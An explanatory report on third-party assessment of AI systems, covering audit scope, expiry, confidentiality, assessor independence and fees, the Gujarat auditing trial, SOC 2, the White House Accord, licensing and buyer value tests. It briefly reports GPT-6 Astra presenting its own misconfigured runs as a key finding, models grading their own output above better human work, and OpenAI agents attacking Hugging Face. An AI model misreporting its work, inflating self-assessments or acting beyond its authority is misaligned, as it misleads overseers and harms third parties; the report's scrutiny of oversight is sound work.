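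Without the missing records, an assessor could easily overlook a failure. Suppose the software misses 10% of good applicants of either sex when their applications were in its training data, but 15% of good men and 30% of good women when they were not. If 80% of the test applications were in the training data, the test would show it missing 11% of good men and 14% of good women. That three-point gap would pass, even though the gap for new applicants is 15 points.

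Assessors who are refused access to recruiters can't check whether their test matches how recruiters use the system. The test might count the top 50 applicants as recommended, while busy recruiters call only the first ten. The test result would be correct, but it would describe a hiring process the employer doesn't use.

An assessor who can't fill such a gap can still report a narrower claim, such as that the version the vendor supplied had a three-point difference on these 2,000 applications. The report would be accurate, and the employer could see what was missing. But a company can write a persuasive assurance case by leaving out whatever would undermine it, so an assessor has to look for missing claims as well as check the ones that are there.

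### When a conclusion expires

The assurance case for the ranking software depends on a particular version and a particular use. The test results may no longer apply if the vendor retrains the model, or changes only a filter or a setting. They may also no longer apply even if the software stays the same, for instance if the employer starts using it to hire managers, or if applicants start writing their CVs with AI.

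The simplest remedy is a fixed expiry date, like the one-year limit on New York's bias audits. This makes it clear when the next assessment is due, without anyone having to judge whether a change matters. But the date has little to do with when the software changes. If a vendor releases an update every month, and each has a 5% chance of overturning the result, a year-old conclusion has about a 54% chance of still holding.

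Reviews triggered by changes follow the software more closely, but someone has to define how large a change must be to matter, and Brundage and colleagues point out that there is no consensus on this for AI. Suppose a review is due whenever an update widens the gap between men and women by two points. Six updates of one point each would widen it by six points without triggering a review, unless the vendor compares each version with the one the assessor examined. The assessor also depends on the vendor to report updates, and the vendor may not know that an employer has started hiring for different jobs.

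In continuous monitoring, software constantly checks the system's behaviour and raises an alert when something changes. This can catch unannounced changes, including changes in the applicants. However, it covers only what someone has found a way to measure automatically, and it produces false alarms. A daily check with a 5% chance of a false alarm will produce about 18 a year, and staff who investigate them all may ignore the next real alert.

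Brundage and colleagues would combine the three according to how fast what is being checked changes. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as a company's governance, once or twice a year. They would review new releases and serious incidents as they happened, and monitor the system's behaviour automatically. For the ranking software, that could mean a yearly visit to the vendor, a new fairness test for each retrained model, and a monthly check of who is applying and whom the software recommends.

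Frontier models change so quickly that an assessment's conclusions can be out of date on the day they are published. METR's review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, so it didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model that already existed when the review came out. Anthropic's August risk report covered events only up to a month before publication, a delay that Mowshowitz thought would have seemed fine a year earlier. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that embedded evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months.

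### Secrecy and security

Developers have serious reasons to limit what assessors see. A thief who copied a frontier model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of its training and computing power are commercially sensitive. An assessor who works for several developers might reveal one company's methods to another, even unintentionally. The law can also restrict access, because privacy rules cover some training data and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information.

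Many proposals for protecting confidential information during assessments come from other industries. Assessors can work at the company's offices or on computers that the company supplies and monitors. When one firm considers buying a competitor, a "clean team" may examine the competitor's confidential files but stay out of any decision where the information would give its own side an advantage. An audit firm could divide sensitive material among several people so that no one sees all of it. Contracts can make assessors liable for leaks. GovAI argues that embedding evaluators can make access both deeper and more secure, since they work within the developer's own systems.

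The public doesn't need to see everything an assessor sees. For its 2025 review, METR read both the full and the redacted drafts of Anthropic's report, so it could comment on whether the redactions were reasonable. Readers still have to trust METR, but they no longer depend entirely on Anthropic's judgment of what to redact.

Cryptography might eventually reduce how much anyone has to reveal. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can prove a statement about private data without disclosing the data. For example, it could publish a tamper-evident fingerprint of its model, then prove that the model with that fingerprint got a certain score. These proofs still take too much computing power to be practical for frontier models. In a related approach, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tried a system that runs an evaluation inside a sealed part of a chip, which hides the tests from the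 company and the model from the evaluator. So far, they have tried it only with small models that aren't in commercial use.

Assessors also need to keep their test questions secret so that the questions don't end up in training data. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at or keep the questions without permission.

Developers worried about stolen weights have a good reason to keep an assessor's laptop out of the building, but a poor reason to refuse an interview about who approved a release. Most of what an assessor would want from the vendor of the ranking software, such as test results and a list of training data, is far less dangerous than a frontier model's weights, although the vendor would have to protect applicants' personal details. Brundage and colleagues recommend that when a company refuses access without an adequate reason, auditors should count the refusal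 against it. Otherwise, a company could get a better report by withholding evidence of problems.

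## Who carries out assessments and who pays them

In most AI assessments, the company being assessed chooses the assessor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again the next year. This can lead an assessor to write a lenient report even when it has seen all the evidence.

### Five kinds of assessor

Accounting firms are good at collecting evidence, recording it and taking responsibility for a signed conclusion, and their profession has had rules on independence for decades. They are weaker on technical questions, and in the first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act they mostly avoided judging the platforms' algorithms. If the vendor of the ranking software hired an accounting firm, the firm would probably check carefully whether the vendor's engineers followed the release procedure, but say little about the rankings.

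Certifiers such as BSI apply a published standard to many clients in much the same way, and accreditation bodies check how they do it. This makes certificates easier to compare, but certifiers have little room to investigate problems the standard doesn't cover.

Testing companies run the software and measure what it does. They tend to know more than accountants about how models fail. But many are young firms with few clients, so losing one hurts them financially. Outsiders also can't easily check tests that a firm keeps private.

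Non-profit evaluators such as METR have some of the deepest knowledge of frontier models, and donations can free them from relying on fees. But they are small and concentrate on catastrophic risks, so they are unlikely to assess hiring software.

Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, don't need developers' money, and they can draw on classified weapons knowledge that no private firm has. But they usually depend on developers' cooperation, and a new government can change their priorities. They also can't test every commercial product.

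Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a company that sells AI assurance, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals understand governance, controls and evidence, and that neither background qualifies anyone to assess everything. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack some of the expertise could subcontract or form consortia. For the ranking software, an accounting firm might check the vendor's records while a testing company ran the applications.

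### What the fee does

Suppose an assessor charges a vendor $50,000 a year and hopes to keep it as a client for another four years, earning $200,000. If an unfavourable report raises the chance of losing the vendor by 50 percentage points, it costs the assessor $100,000 on average. A lenient report might damage the assessor's reputation if it is exposed. If the chance of exposure is 5% and the resulting loss is $1 million, the average cost is $50,000, so the assessor loses less by being lenient.

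Few assessors would make this calculation consciously. The pressure is more likely to affect their judgment calls, such as whether four missing signatures are a major or minor problem.

Letting the vendor choose its assessor makes this worse. If the vendor's software should fail and each assessor has a 20% chance of passing it anyway, a vendor that consults three assessors before choosing one has about a 49% chance of finding at least one who would pass it. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent vendors from shopping for a lenient assessor. They also want assessors to disclose financial relationships, and they want a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and audit firms.

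A firm that also advises the company it assesses, or sells that company's products, stands to lose that business as well as its audit fee. In September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking the models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

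Anthropic and Accenture already did a lot of business together. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use its Claude models. No customer has a larger deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, than Accenture, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). A damaging report on Claude would therefore hurt a product that Accenture helps to sell.

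On the day of the announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators. Under its minimum conditions for independence, developers don't own or govern the evaluator, the two have no other significant commercial business, and no payment depends on the findings. Accenture seems to fail the second condition. Anthropic later set its own criteria, under which evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has a better case under these criteria, because with annual revenue of tens of billions of dollars, it could survive losing any one client more easily than a start-up could.

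Anthropic has been fairly open about the problem of paying its own assessor. Stanciuc reports that it would prefer a pooled fund or a government to pay, and that it is paying Accenture directly because neither source of funding exists yet. Anthropic also has other evaluators, including METR and SecureBio.

### Independence without a fee

An assessor that takes no fee can still have conflicts of interest. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw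 whatever authority METR has.

METR publicly called the evidence in Anthropic's risk report inadequate. A friendly evaluator could have left that criticism out, so its publication is the best evidence against the first complaint.

The other two complaints are harder to answer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team inside Anthropic has six members, which is not many for one of the world's largest AI developers. The team has better terms than METR had before. Anthropic gave up its veto over publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. But the arrangement is still voluntary. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful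 oversight.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on whether it matters how assessors are paid comes from audits of industrial pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. 3ie, which funds and publishes evaluations of development programmes, calls the experiment the first randomised controlled trial of an environmental regulation.

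The researchers left 240 plants under the old system, in which each plant chose and paid its auditor. For the other 233, they made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- They sent an independent technical agency to repeat a random sample of each auditor's readings, for the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
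- In the second year, they paid auditors a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. They reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, when the true share was about 59%. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant falsely as compliant. The plants then reduced their emissions modestly, by roughly a fifth of a standard deviation on average, even though the researchers had changed only the auditors' incentives and not the pollution limits.

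The experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. An auditor who no longer fears losing a client might still skip the measurements to save money, and back-checks would discourage that. A government that copied only the central fund might therefore get a much weaker result.

### How far Gujarat carries over

Among the AI assessments described, New York City's bias audit is probably the closest match. Employers or vendors choose and pay the auditor, and many of them need the same service. The city has fixed the formula, so a second auditor could check the result. The city could assign auditors from a list, collect a flat fee from employers and recalculate a sample of the results. These checks would have to be more thorough than the city's reviews of published audits so far.

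Even then, honest figures might have little effect in New York. The city's law sets no minimum impact ratio, whereas Gujarat's plants risked action from a regulator if an auditor reported high emissions. An employer can also decide that the law doesn't cover its software and publish nothing, while a plant couldn't easily deny that it had emissions to measure.

Other assessments are harder to back-check because honest assessors often disagree, so a back-checker who gets a different answer can't be sure that the first assessor was dishonest.

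Suppose that 75% of vendors deserve to pass an assessment of how they manage fairness, and that two honest assessors reach the same verdict 75% of the time. An assessor who passes every vendor will also agree 75% of the time with an honest assessor who rechecks the work. The agreement rate therefore can't distinguish the honest assessor from the lenient one.

The direction of disagreements between an assessor and back-checkers can reveal bias. In 40 back-checks, an honest assessor and one who passes everybody would each disagree with the back-checker about ten times. The honest assessor would be more lenient than the back-checker in about five of those cases, and the one who passes everybody would be more lenient in all ten. An honest assessor would have only about one chance in 1,000 of being more lenient in all ten. Back-checks could therefore work even where measurements are unsettled,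 if an overseer did enough of them on each assessor and looked for bias instead of punishing every difference. They would still miss any fault that assessors and back-checkers both overlook.

Paying assessors a bonus for accuracy is riskier. In Gujarat, the agency could check a reading by measuring the same chimney again. A verdict on how well the vendor manages fairness can't be checked that way. In practice it would count as "accurate" if it matched the back-checker's verdict, so assessors would learn to give the conventional answer.

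Random assignment also needs a large enough pool of assessors. Perhaps only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier developer, and some of them specialise in one risk, such as biological weapons. A developer that takes part voluntarily could also withdraw if it were assigned a strict assessor. Central payment would be easier to copy. For example, developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their spending on AI, and an independent board could use it to hire the assessors.

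### SOC 2 and the problem of fast reports

SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) is the assessment that buyers of business software in America are most likely to ask for, and only a certified public accountant can carry it out. Journal of Accountancy (2026), the magazine of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), describes SOC reports as giving a provider's customers independent assurance that controls over their data "are suitably designed and operating effectively".

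For a SOC 2 report, the provider first writes a description of its system and controls. The criteria come from the AICPA and cover security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", which means processing data completely, accurately and on time. Every report covers security, and the provider chooses which of the others to add. In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the provider's controls were suitably designed as of one date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. A Type 2 report lists each test and any exceptions, so a customer can see what went wrong even if the overall opinion is favourable.

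For the ranking software, an accountant might check that former employees lose access to the applicant database and that somebody approves each change to the software. These checks help protect the addresses and employment histories that applicants submit. But SOC 2's criteria contain nothing specific to AI, such as tests for bias or invented facts. The closest are the criteria for processing integrity, but software could meet them while ranking the worst applicants first, as long as it handled every application exactly as its makers intended. The AICPA is trying to fill this gap with its new offering, which adds AIUC-1.

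In 2026, the accounting profession's own publications began to warn about quality. Technology companies sell tools that automatically collect evidence for SOC 2 examinations, and some advertise reports that are "fast and easy". According to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘Fast and Easy’ Threaten SOC Credibility*, accountants who do these examinations say the tools make the work quicker and more efficient, but the marketing pressures firms to cut corners to compete with high-volume rivals. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, said professionals were seeing signs that speed "may come at the expense of quality and objectivity".

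Automation can improve an assessment. A tool could check all 40 of the vendor's releases for a signature, when an auditor might sample only five. Automation becomes a problem if the tool also supplies the policies, the description of the system and a draft of the report. The accountant may then be checking one part of the tool's template against another, and two very different companies can end up with nearly identical reports.

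The tools have also changed who brings in the work. If a tool's maker recommends an accounting firm to its customers, the firm has a reason to keep the maker happy as well as the client. In April 2026, the AICPA published a resource on the risks of such arrangements. According to Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026), its message was that a SOC report is valuable only if the auditor's scope, timing, evidence and conclusions follow professional standards and not a commercial relationship. KPMG adds that when an auditor breaks the independence rules, the client suffers, because its report loses credibility. (Both firms carry out audits and compete with cheaper rivals, so they have a commercial interest in these warnings too.)

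A customer who sees only one report would struggle to tell if it was bad, but someone who sees all of a firm's reports can spot a suspicious pattern. Suppose an accountant performs 60 tests for each client, and each test has a 2% chance of turning up an exception. About 30% of honest reports would then contain no exceptions, so a single clean report doesn't show that the accountant did anything wrong. But the odds against ten honest reports in a row being clean would be more than 100,000 to one.

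American accounting firms review each other's work, and the AICPA has begun to watch reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work more closely. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a plan for AICPA staff, from 1 June 2026, to identify upcoming reviews of these firms, contact the lead reviewers early and help them choose which engagements to examine. A firm that does badly in a review may have to revise its quality management or let an outsider review its completed work. The reviewers are still accountants, though, and the AICPA both promotes SOC 2 and helps to supervise its quality.

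### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) calls for outside assessors, but no profession's rules govern their work. President Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight in the accord. A developer monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that these controls operate as intended, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether they work. An independent board committee receives reports from all three and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

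The original accord had no deadlines, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists some that the companies agreed to in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting. None of these deadlines is for the auditors to finish their work.

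Oddly, the companies will hire their auditors up to a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors will check. An auditor could use that month to push for stricter standards, but if it helped write them, it would then be assessing its own work. The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices together, so they will have a large part in choosing the criteria for their own audits.

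Desai complains that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might give a large team a year and full access, while the other might ask a consultancy to examine a few of the controls it helped design. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of assessors' work, with lighter expectations for smaller developers.

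A commentary on Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) makes a similar case. Its summary says that a credible market would protect the public, and also protect careful auditors "from being undercut by those who don't" do the work properly. That protection is also in the author's interest. Schellman and other established firms would gain from rules that excluded cheaper competitors, and could gain even more if the rules required accreditations they already hold. Their complaint that the accord lacks definitions is still correct, as anyone who reads it can confirm. Their commercial interest is more a reason to examine the definitions they propose than to doubt the complaint.

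The accord has no enforcement either. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. According to the text, the commitments might eventually become law.

### Training, inspecting and suing assessors

The British government wants to build a profession of AI assessors. In its 2025 roadmap, it decided against certifying assessors' processes for the time being. It planned a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills that assessors need, as a step towards certifying or registering individual assessors. It also wanted the consortium to work out what information assessors need from companies, and it set aside £11 million for new assessment methods.

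Better training would help assessors avoid honest mistakes. An assessor who knows about construct validity might ask why the vendor counts agreement with recruiters as accuracy. A code of ethics also gives assessors a standard to cite when a client pressures them. But under the plan, the client still chooses and pays the assessor, and assessors can ignore the code because it is voluntary.

Accreditation bodies check firms instead of individuals, and can withdraw their approval. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme for frontier auditors with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities, so that a firm could qualify to assess cybersecurity without expertise in biological risks. As with ISO/IEC 42006, accreditation mostly covers whether a firm has suitable people and procedures, which is only indirect evidence of whether its reports are right.

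A public overseer would review the assessment reports themselves. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies. Congress created the board in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from consulting for the company than from auditing it. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. It could recheck assessors' work and notice a firm that never finds anything wrong. However, the new institution would need scarce AI experts, probably the same ones that developers and assessors are trying to hire.

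Liability would make assessors pay for bad work after the event. In the earlier example, the assessor gained an average of $100,000 from leniency and had a 5% chance of exposure, so a court award would need to exceed $2 million to cancel that gain. Liability and an overseer's back-checks work better together, because if the checks raised the chance of exposure to 20%, an award of $500,000 would be enough.

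One drawback is that a small testing company might be unable to pay either amount, while a large one might protect itself by writing narrower conclusions. Another is that applicants would have trouble proving that a careless assessment cost them a job. Most of the current debate is about suing developers, not assessors. Duball quotes Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, calling for "robust legal liability" for AI harms, and notes that OpenAI faces a class action over its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

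Developer liability could make assessment more valuable, because a company that expects lawsuits wants to find problems first. It could also tempt developers to buy favourable reports to use as a defence in court. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors who act in good faith from some legal risks, but only if the auditors follow established best practice and victims still have someone to sue.

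### Whether assessors should need a licence

A licence is stricter than accreditation or a professional title because nobody can do the work without one. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. A discussion draft would have the federal government license the auditors of frontier developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft from June, also includes independent verification.

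The argument for licensing is that it limits which assessors a developer can choose. A company can still shop around, but only among assessors who have met a minimum standard. An assessor who sells favourable reports can lose the right to practise, which is far worse than losing one client. It would also matter less that the accord doesn't define "qualified" and "independent", since the licensing authority would have to define them.

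One argument against licensing AI assessors is that few people can do this work. If the rules favoured accountants' qualifications, they could exclude the small non-profits that understand frontier models best. If they required years of experience, hardly anyone would qualify. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A licensing exam written in 2026 might test methods that are useless by 2028. A government that controls licences could also refuse one to an evaluator whose findings it dislikes.

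Anthropic would benefit from a rule that let it choose any evaluator, but these objections would matter whoever wrote the bill. A government could address some of them by offering provisional licences, licensing each speciality separately, and allowing appeals to a court.

Environmental auditors in Gujarat already needed the regulator's approval to do the work, but they still reported plants as clean when they weren't, which suggests that licensing AI assessors may not be enough on its own. A package of random assignment, central payment, back-checks and, later, a bonus changed the auditors' reports. A licensing authority could make the first three measures a condition of the licence wherever there were enough assessors to assign at random, starting with simple assessments such as New York's bias audits.

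## Whether assessments tell businesses what they need to know

Better-paid and better-supervised assessors would give more honest answers, but only to the questions in their contracts, and companies often care about other questions. For example, a logistics company whose staff label 10,000 customs documents a month might consider buying an AI tool to do the labelling. The manager who would use the tool wants to know whether it works on these documents, and the board wants to know whether it is worth the money. The company's investors and insurer want to know who bears the loss if a mislabelled shipment leads to a lawsuit.

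| Question | Who mainly asks | What helps to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work on our tasks? | Buyers | A performance assessment, if it uses the buyer's own cases |
| Will the vendor notice problems and fix them? | Buyers and investors | A governance assessment |
| Is it legal? | Boards and investors | A conformity assessment |
| Is it worth the money? | Boards, buyers and investors | Usually none of the three |
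| Who bears the loss if it fails? | Boards, investors and insurers | The law, contracts and insurance policies; assessments help only to estimate how likely a loss is |

Assessments usually don't cover value for money, even when investors are among the intended readers. Brundage and colleagues argue that investors and insurers need reliable ways to verify that an AI developer's promised safeguards exist, and they expect audits to make people more confident about investing. The audits they propose cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. A disaster in any of these areas could ruin an investment, so the audit would be useful to an investor, but it wouldn't show whether customers get enough out of the product to keep paying for it.

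Assessors have a good reason to leave value out. A tool's value depends on how many documents the buyer handles, what it pays its staff and what a mistake costs it, and an assessor working for the vendor knows none of these. The same tool can pay for itself at one company and lose money at another. The buyer therefore has to assess value itself or hire someone to do it.

### Testing on the buyer's own work

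Most vendors have some test results, but models that score about the same on general tests can differ a lot on one company's work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found this when it tested models on its own work. In the first round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

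*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how AI models performed on tasks that Epoch graded against the requirements it would expect an employee to meet. A model needed 100% on a task before Epoch would consider handing it over. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have earned their marks on the easier requirements.

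Epoch needed a reviewer with much the same skills as the person the AI was supposed to replace to check GPT-6 Astra's work. The AI ran a small experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who knew little about such experiments could easily have believed it.

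Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch has partly automated that step. Removing tasks that a model can already do lowers the average, so 65% is not an estimate of how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports a newer test, from November, in which again none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of general capabilities, which combines results from many benchmarks. On Epoch's own tasks, however, Fable met an average of 82% of the requirements and Astra 65%, so Astra left about twice as many for somebody at Epoch to find and fix. A buyer who relied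 on the index would have had no reason to prefer either model.

The 17-point gap comes from a fairly small number of hand-graded tasks at one organisation. A logistics company might find a smaller gap, or find that Astra was better at customs documents. The result is therefore a weak reason to choose Fable, though it gives companies good reason to run their own tests.

A test's scores also depend on how it adds up results. Epoch's average gives credit for partly finished work. The Remote Labor Index instead measures the share of freelance projects that human judges think an AI agent completed at least as well as a paid professional. The highest rate in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* was 15.8%, for the older Fable 5. The two tests use different tasks and models, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the all-or-nothing count would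 produce lower scores even on identical work. If a task has ten requirements, and a model meets each of them 90% of the time independently of the others, it meets all ten only about 35% of the time. A buyer whose staff can easily repair a nearly correct document might prefer the average, while one that wants to send documents out unread needs to know the share that are completely right.

Even realistic tests can leave out much of a job. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three tests of economically valuable work, including the Remote Labor Index. They expect AI systems that do better on such tests to be more useful in practice, but the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do the whole job. At the logistics company, for instance, a test of labelling wouldn't cover phoning a shipper who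 forgot to attach a form.

The company could run its own test by drawing documents at random from last month's work and having experienced staff decide the correct labels before they see the tool's answers. A random sample will include some of the smudged and half-completed forms that a vendor might leave out of a demonstration. Staff would then grade the tool by the standard they apply to each other. The company shouldn't use the same model to grade its own output, because Hong found that models rated their own output above better work by people.

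### Working out whether a tool pays

The logistics company now has an error rate, but it also has to decide how many errors it can afford. Suppose the tool costs $25,000 a month and saves six minutes on each document. Over 10,000 documents that is 1,000 hours, which at $40 an hour is worth $40,000. If the tool made no mistakes, the company would gain $15,000 a month. If each error takes an hour to fix, the gain shrinks quickly:

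| Error rate | Errors a month | Cost of fixing them | Monthly gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | $0 | $15,000 |
| 2% | 200 | $8,000 | $7,000 |
| 3.75% | 375 | $15,000 | $0 |
| 4% | 400 | $16,000 | −$1,000 |

An assessor could correctly report that the tool is 96% accurate, which might impress a director, but at that accuracy the company loses $1,000 a month.

For each document, the tool saves $4 of staff time and costs $2.50, which leaves $1.50. An error costs $40, so the company breaks even when 1.50/40, or 3.75%, of its documents have errors. If a typical error cost $200, perhaps because it held up a lorry at a border, the break-even rate would be only 0.75%. A standards body couldn't set one accuracy threshold that suited both cases. The buyer has to work out the threshold from its own business case, and should do so before the test, or it will be tempted to accept whatever score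 the tool gets.

The threshold also determines how big the test should be. Two errors in 100 documents is a 2% error rate, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 7%, so the company wouldn't know whether the tool would make or lose money. Twenty errors in 1,000 documents would narrow the range to between about 1.2% and 3.1%, which is entirely below the 3.75% threshold.

The six-minute figure is still an assumption. To check it, the company needs a baseline, a record of how the work went before the tool arrived. The baseline should include mistakes as well as time, because people make them too. If the staff were already getting 1% of documents wrong, a tool that gets 4% wrong adds 300 errors a month, not 400. Fixing those costs $12,000, so without a baseline the company might reject a tool that gains it $3,000 a month, thinking it would lose $1,000.

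A baseline alone can also mislead, since other things change at the same time. Suppose the average document took 15 minutes before the tool and takes nine now. Over the same months, the average at an office without the tool fell from 15 minutes to 13 because the customs authority simplified a form. The first office would probably have saved those two minutes anyway, so the tool itself saves about four minutes a document, worth roughly $26,700 a month. After the $25,000 fee, that leaves only about $1,700 to cover errors.

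The second office is a comparison group, and it is useful only if it resembles the first. If the company gives the tool to volunteers, they may be its keenest or quickest workers, so it is better to assign the tool at random. The company can randomly select which documents go through the tool or, if staff would share its output with colleagues, which teams get it. The trial should also run long enough for people to get used to it. In the first week, they might be slow because the tool is unfamiliar, or unusually careful because they know managers are watching.

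The costs should include everything the company spends because of the tool, and three items are easy to miss.

- Somebody has to find the errors before anyone can fix them. One minute of checking per document comes to 167 hours, or about $6,700 a month. At a 2% error rate, that takes nearly all of the $7,000 gain. The company could check only the riskiest documents, but more errors would then get through to customers.
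- Connecting the tool to existing systems and training the staff might cost $60,000. With a gain of $7,000 a month, the company would need almost nine months to earn that back, and the vendor might replace the model in the meantime.
- Prices can change. A 30% rise in the fee would add $7,500 a month and wipe out the $7,000 gain. Running costs are already a problem for some companies. About 20% of the people who answered McKinsey's 2026 survey said such costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI, according to Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) in *The state of AI in 2026*.

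The company should also compare the tool with its other options, not only with carrying on as before. In the same survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI coding tools. If the logistics company could build an equally accurate tool and run it for $15,000 a month, it would gain $17,000 at a 2% error rate, so buying the vendor's tool for a gain of $7,000 would be a poor choice.

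An outside assessor could check much of this, including the claim that a tool saved $40,000 a month, because savings can be measured. A board may have good reason to want an independent check, since the manager who chose the tool probably also wrote the report on its success. The company's own finance department or internal auditors could do this more cheaply, provided they don't answer to that manager.

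### From saved hours to profit

A thousand hours a month is the work of about six full-time employees. The company makes $40,000 from those hours only if it uses them, for example by cutting overtime, taking on more customers or not replacing people who leave. If the same staff do the same work at a calmer pace, they are better off, but the company spends an extra $25,000 without earning or saving more elsewhere.

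This may partly explain why many people find AI useful but fewer see it in their company's profits. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, and 50% said it helped them make better decisions. But only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. If the 80% and the 37% are shares of the same respondents, at least 43% said AI had made them more productive but did not attribute any of their organisation's profit to it. Around 6% worked at organisations McKinsey calls high performers, which attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI and describe its effect as significant.

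The 37% is a share of people, though it is often read as a share of companies. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026, and 36% of them worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). Few can have had a comparison group, so some may have credited AI with profits that would have come anyway, while others may have missed a real but modest effect. At a company with $50 million in annual profit, a gain of $7,000 a month is less than 0.2%, too small to notice in the accounts.

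Tinkoff and colleagues point out that the high performers redesign their workflows around AI, while others add it to existing ones. That fits the problem of the unused hours. But companies that are good at reorganising work may be more profitable whatever software they use, and a survey can't separate the two explanations. (McKinsey sells advice on how to do this sort of reorganisation.)

### Asking about value before anyone builds the tool

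One assessment method does cover whether AI brings a net benefit over what an organisation already has. Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University follow a system through about seven stages, from the first idea to monitoring in use. The first stage, which they call the "value proposition", covers this comparison and the problem that the system is meant to solve.

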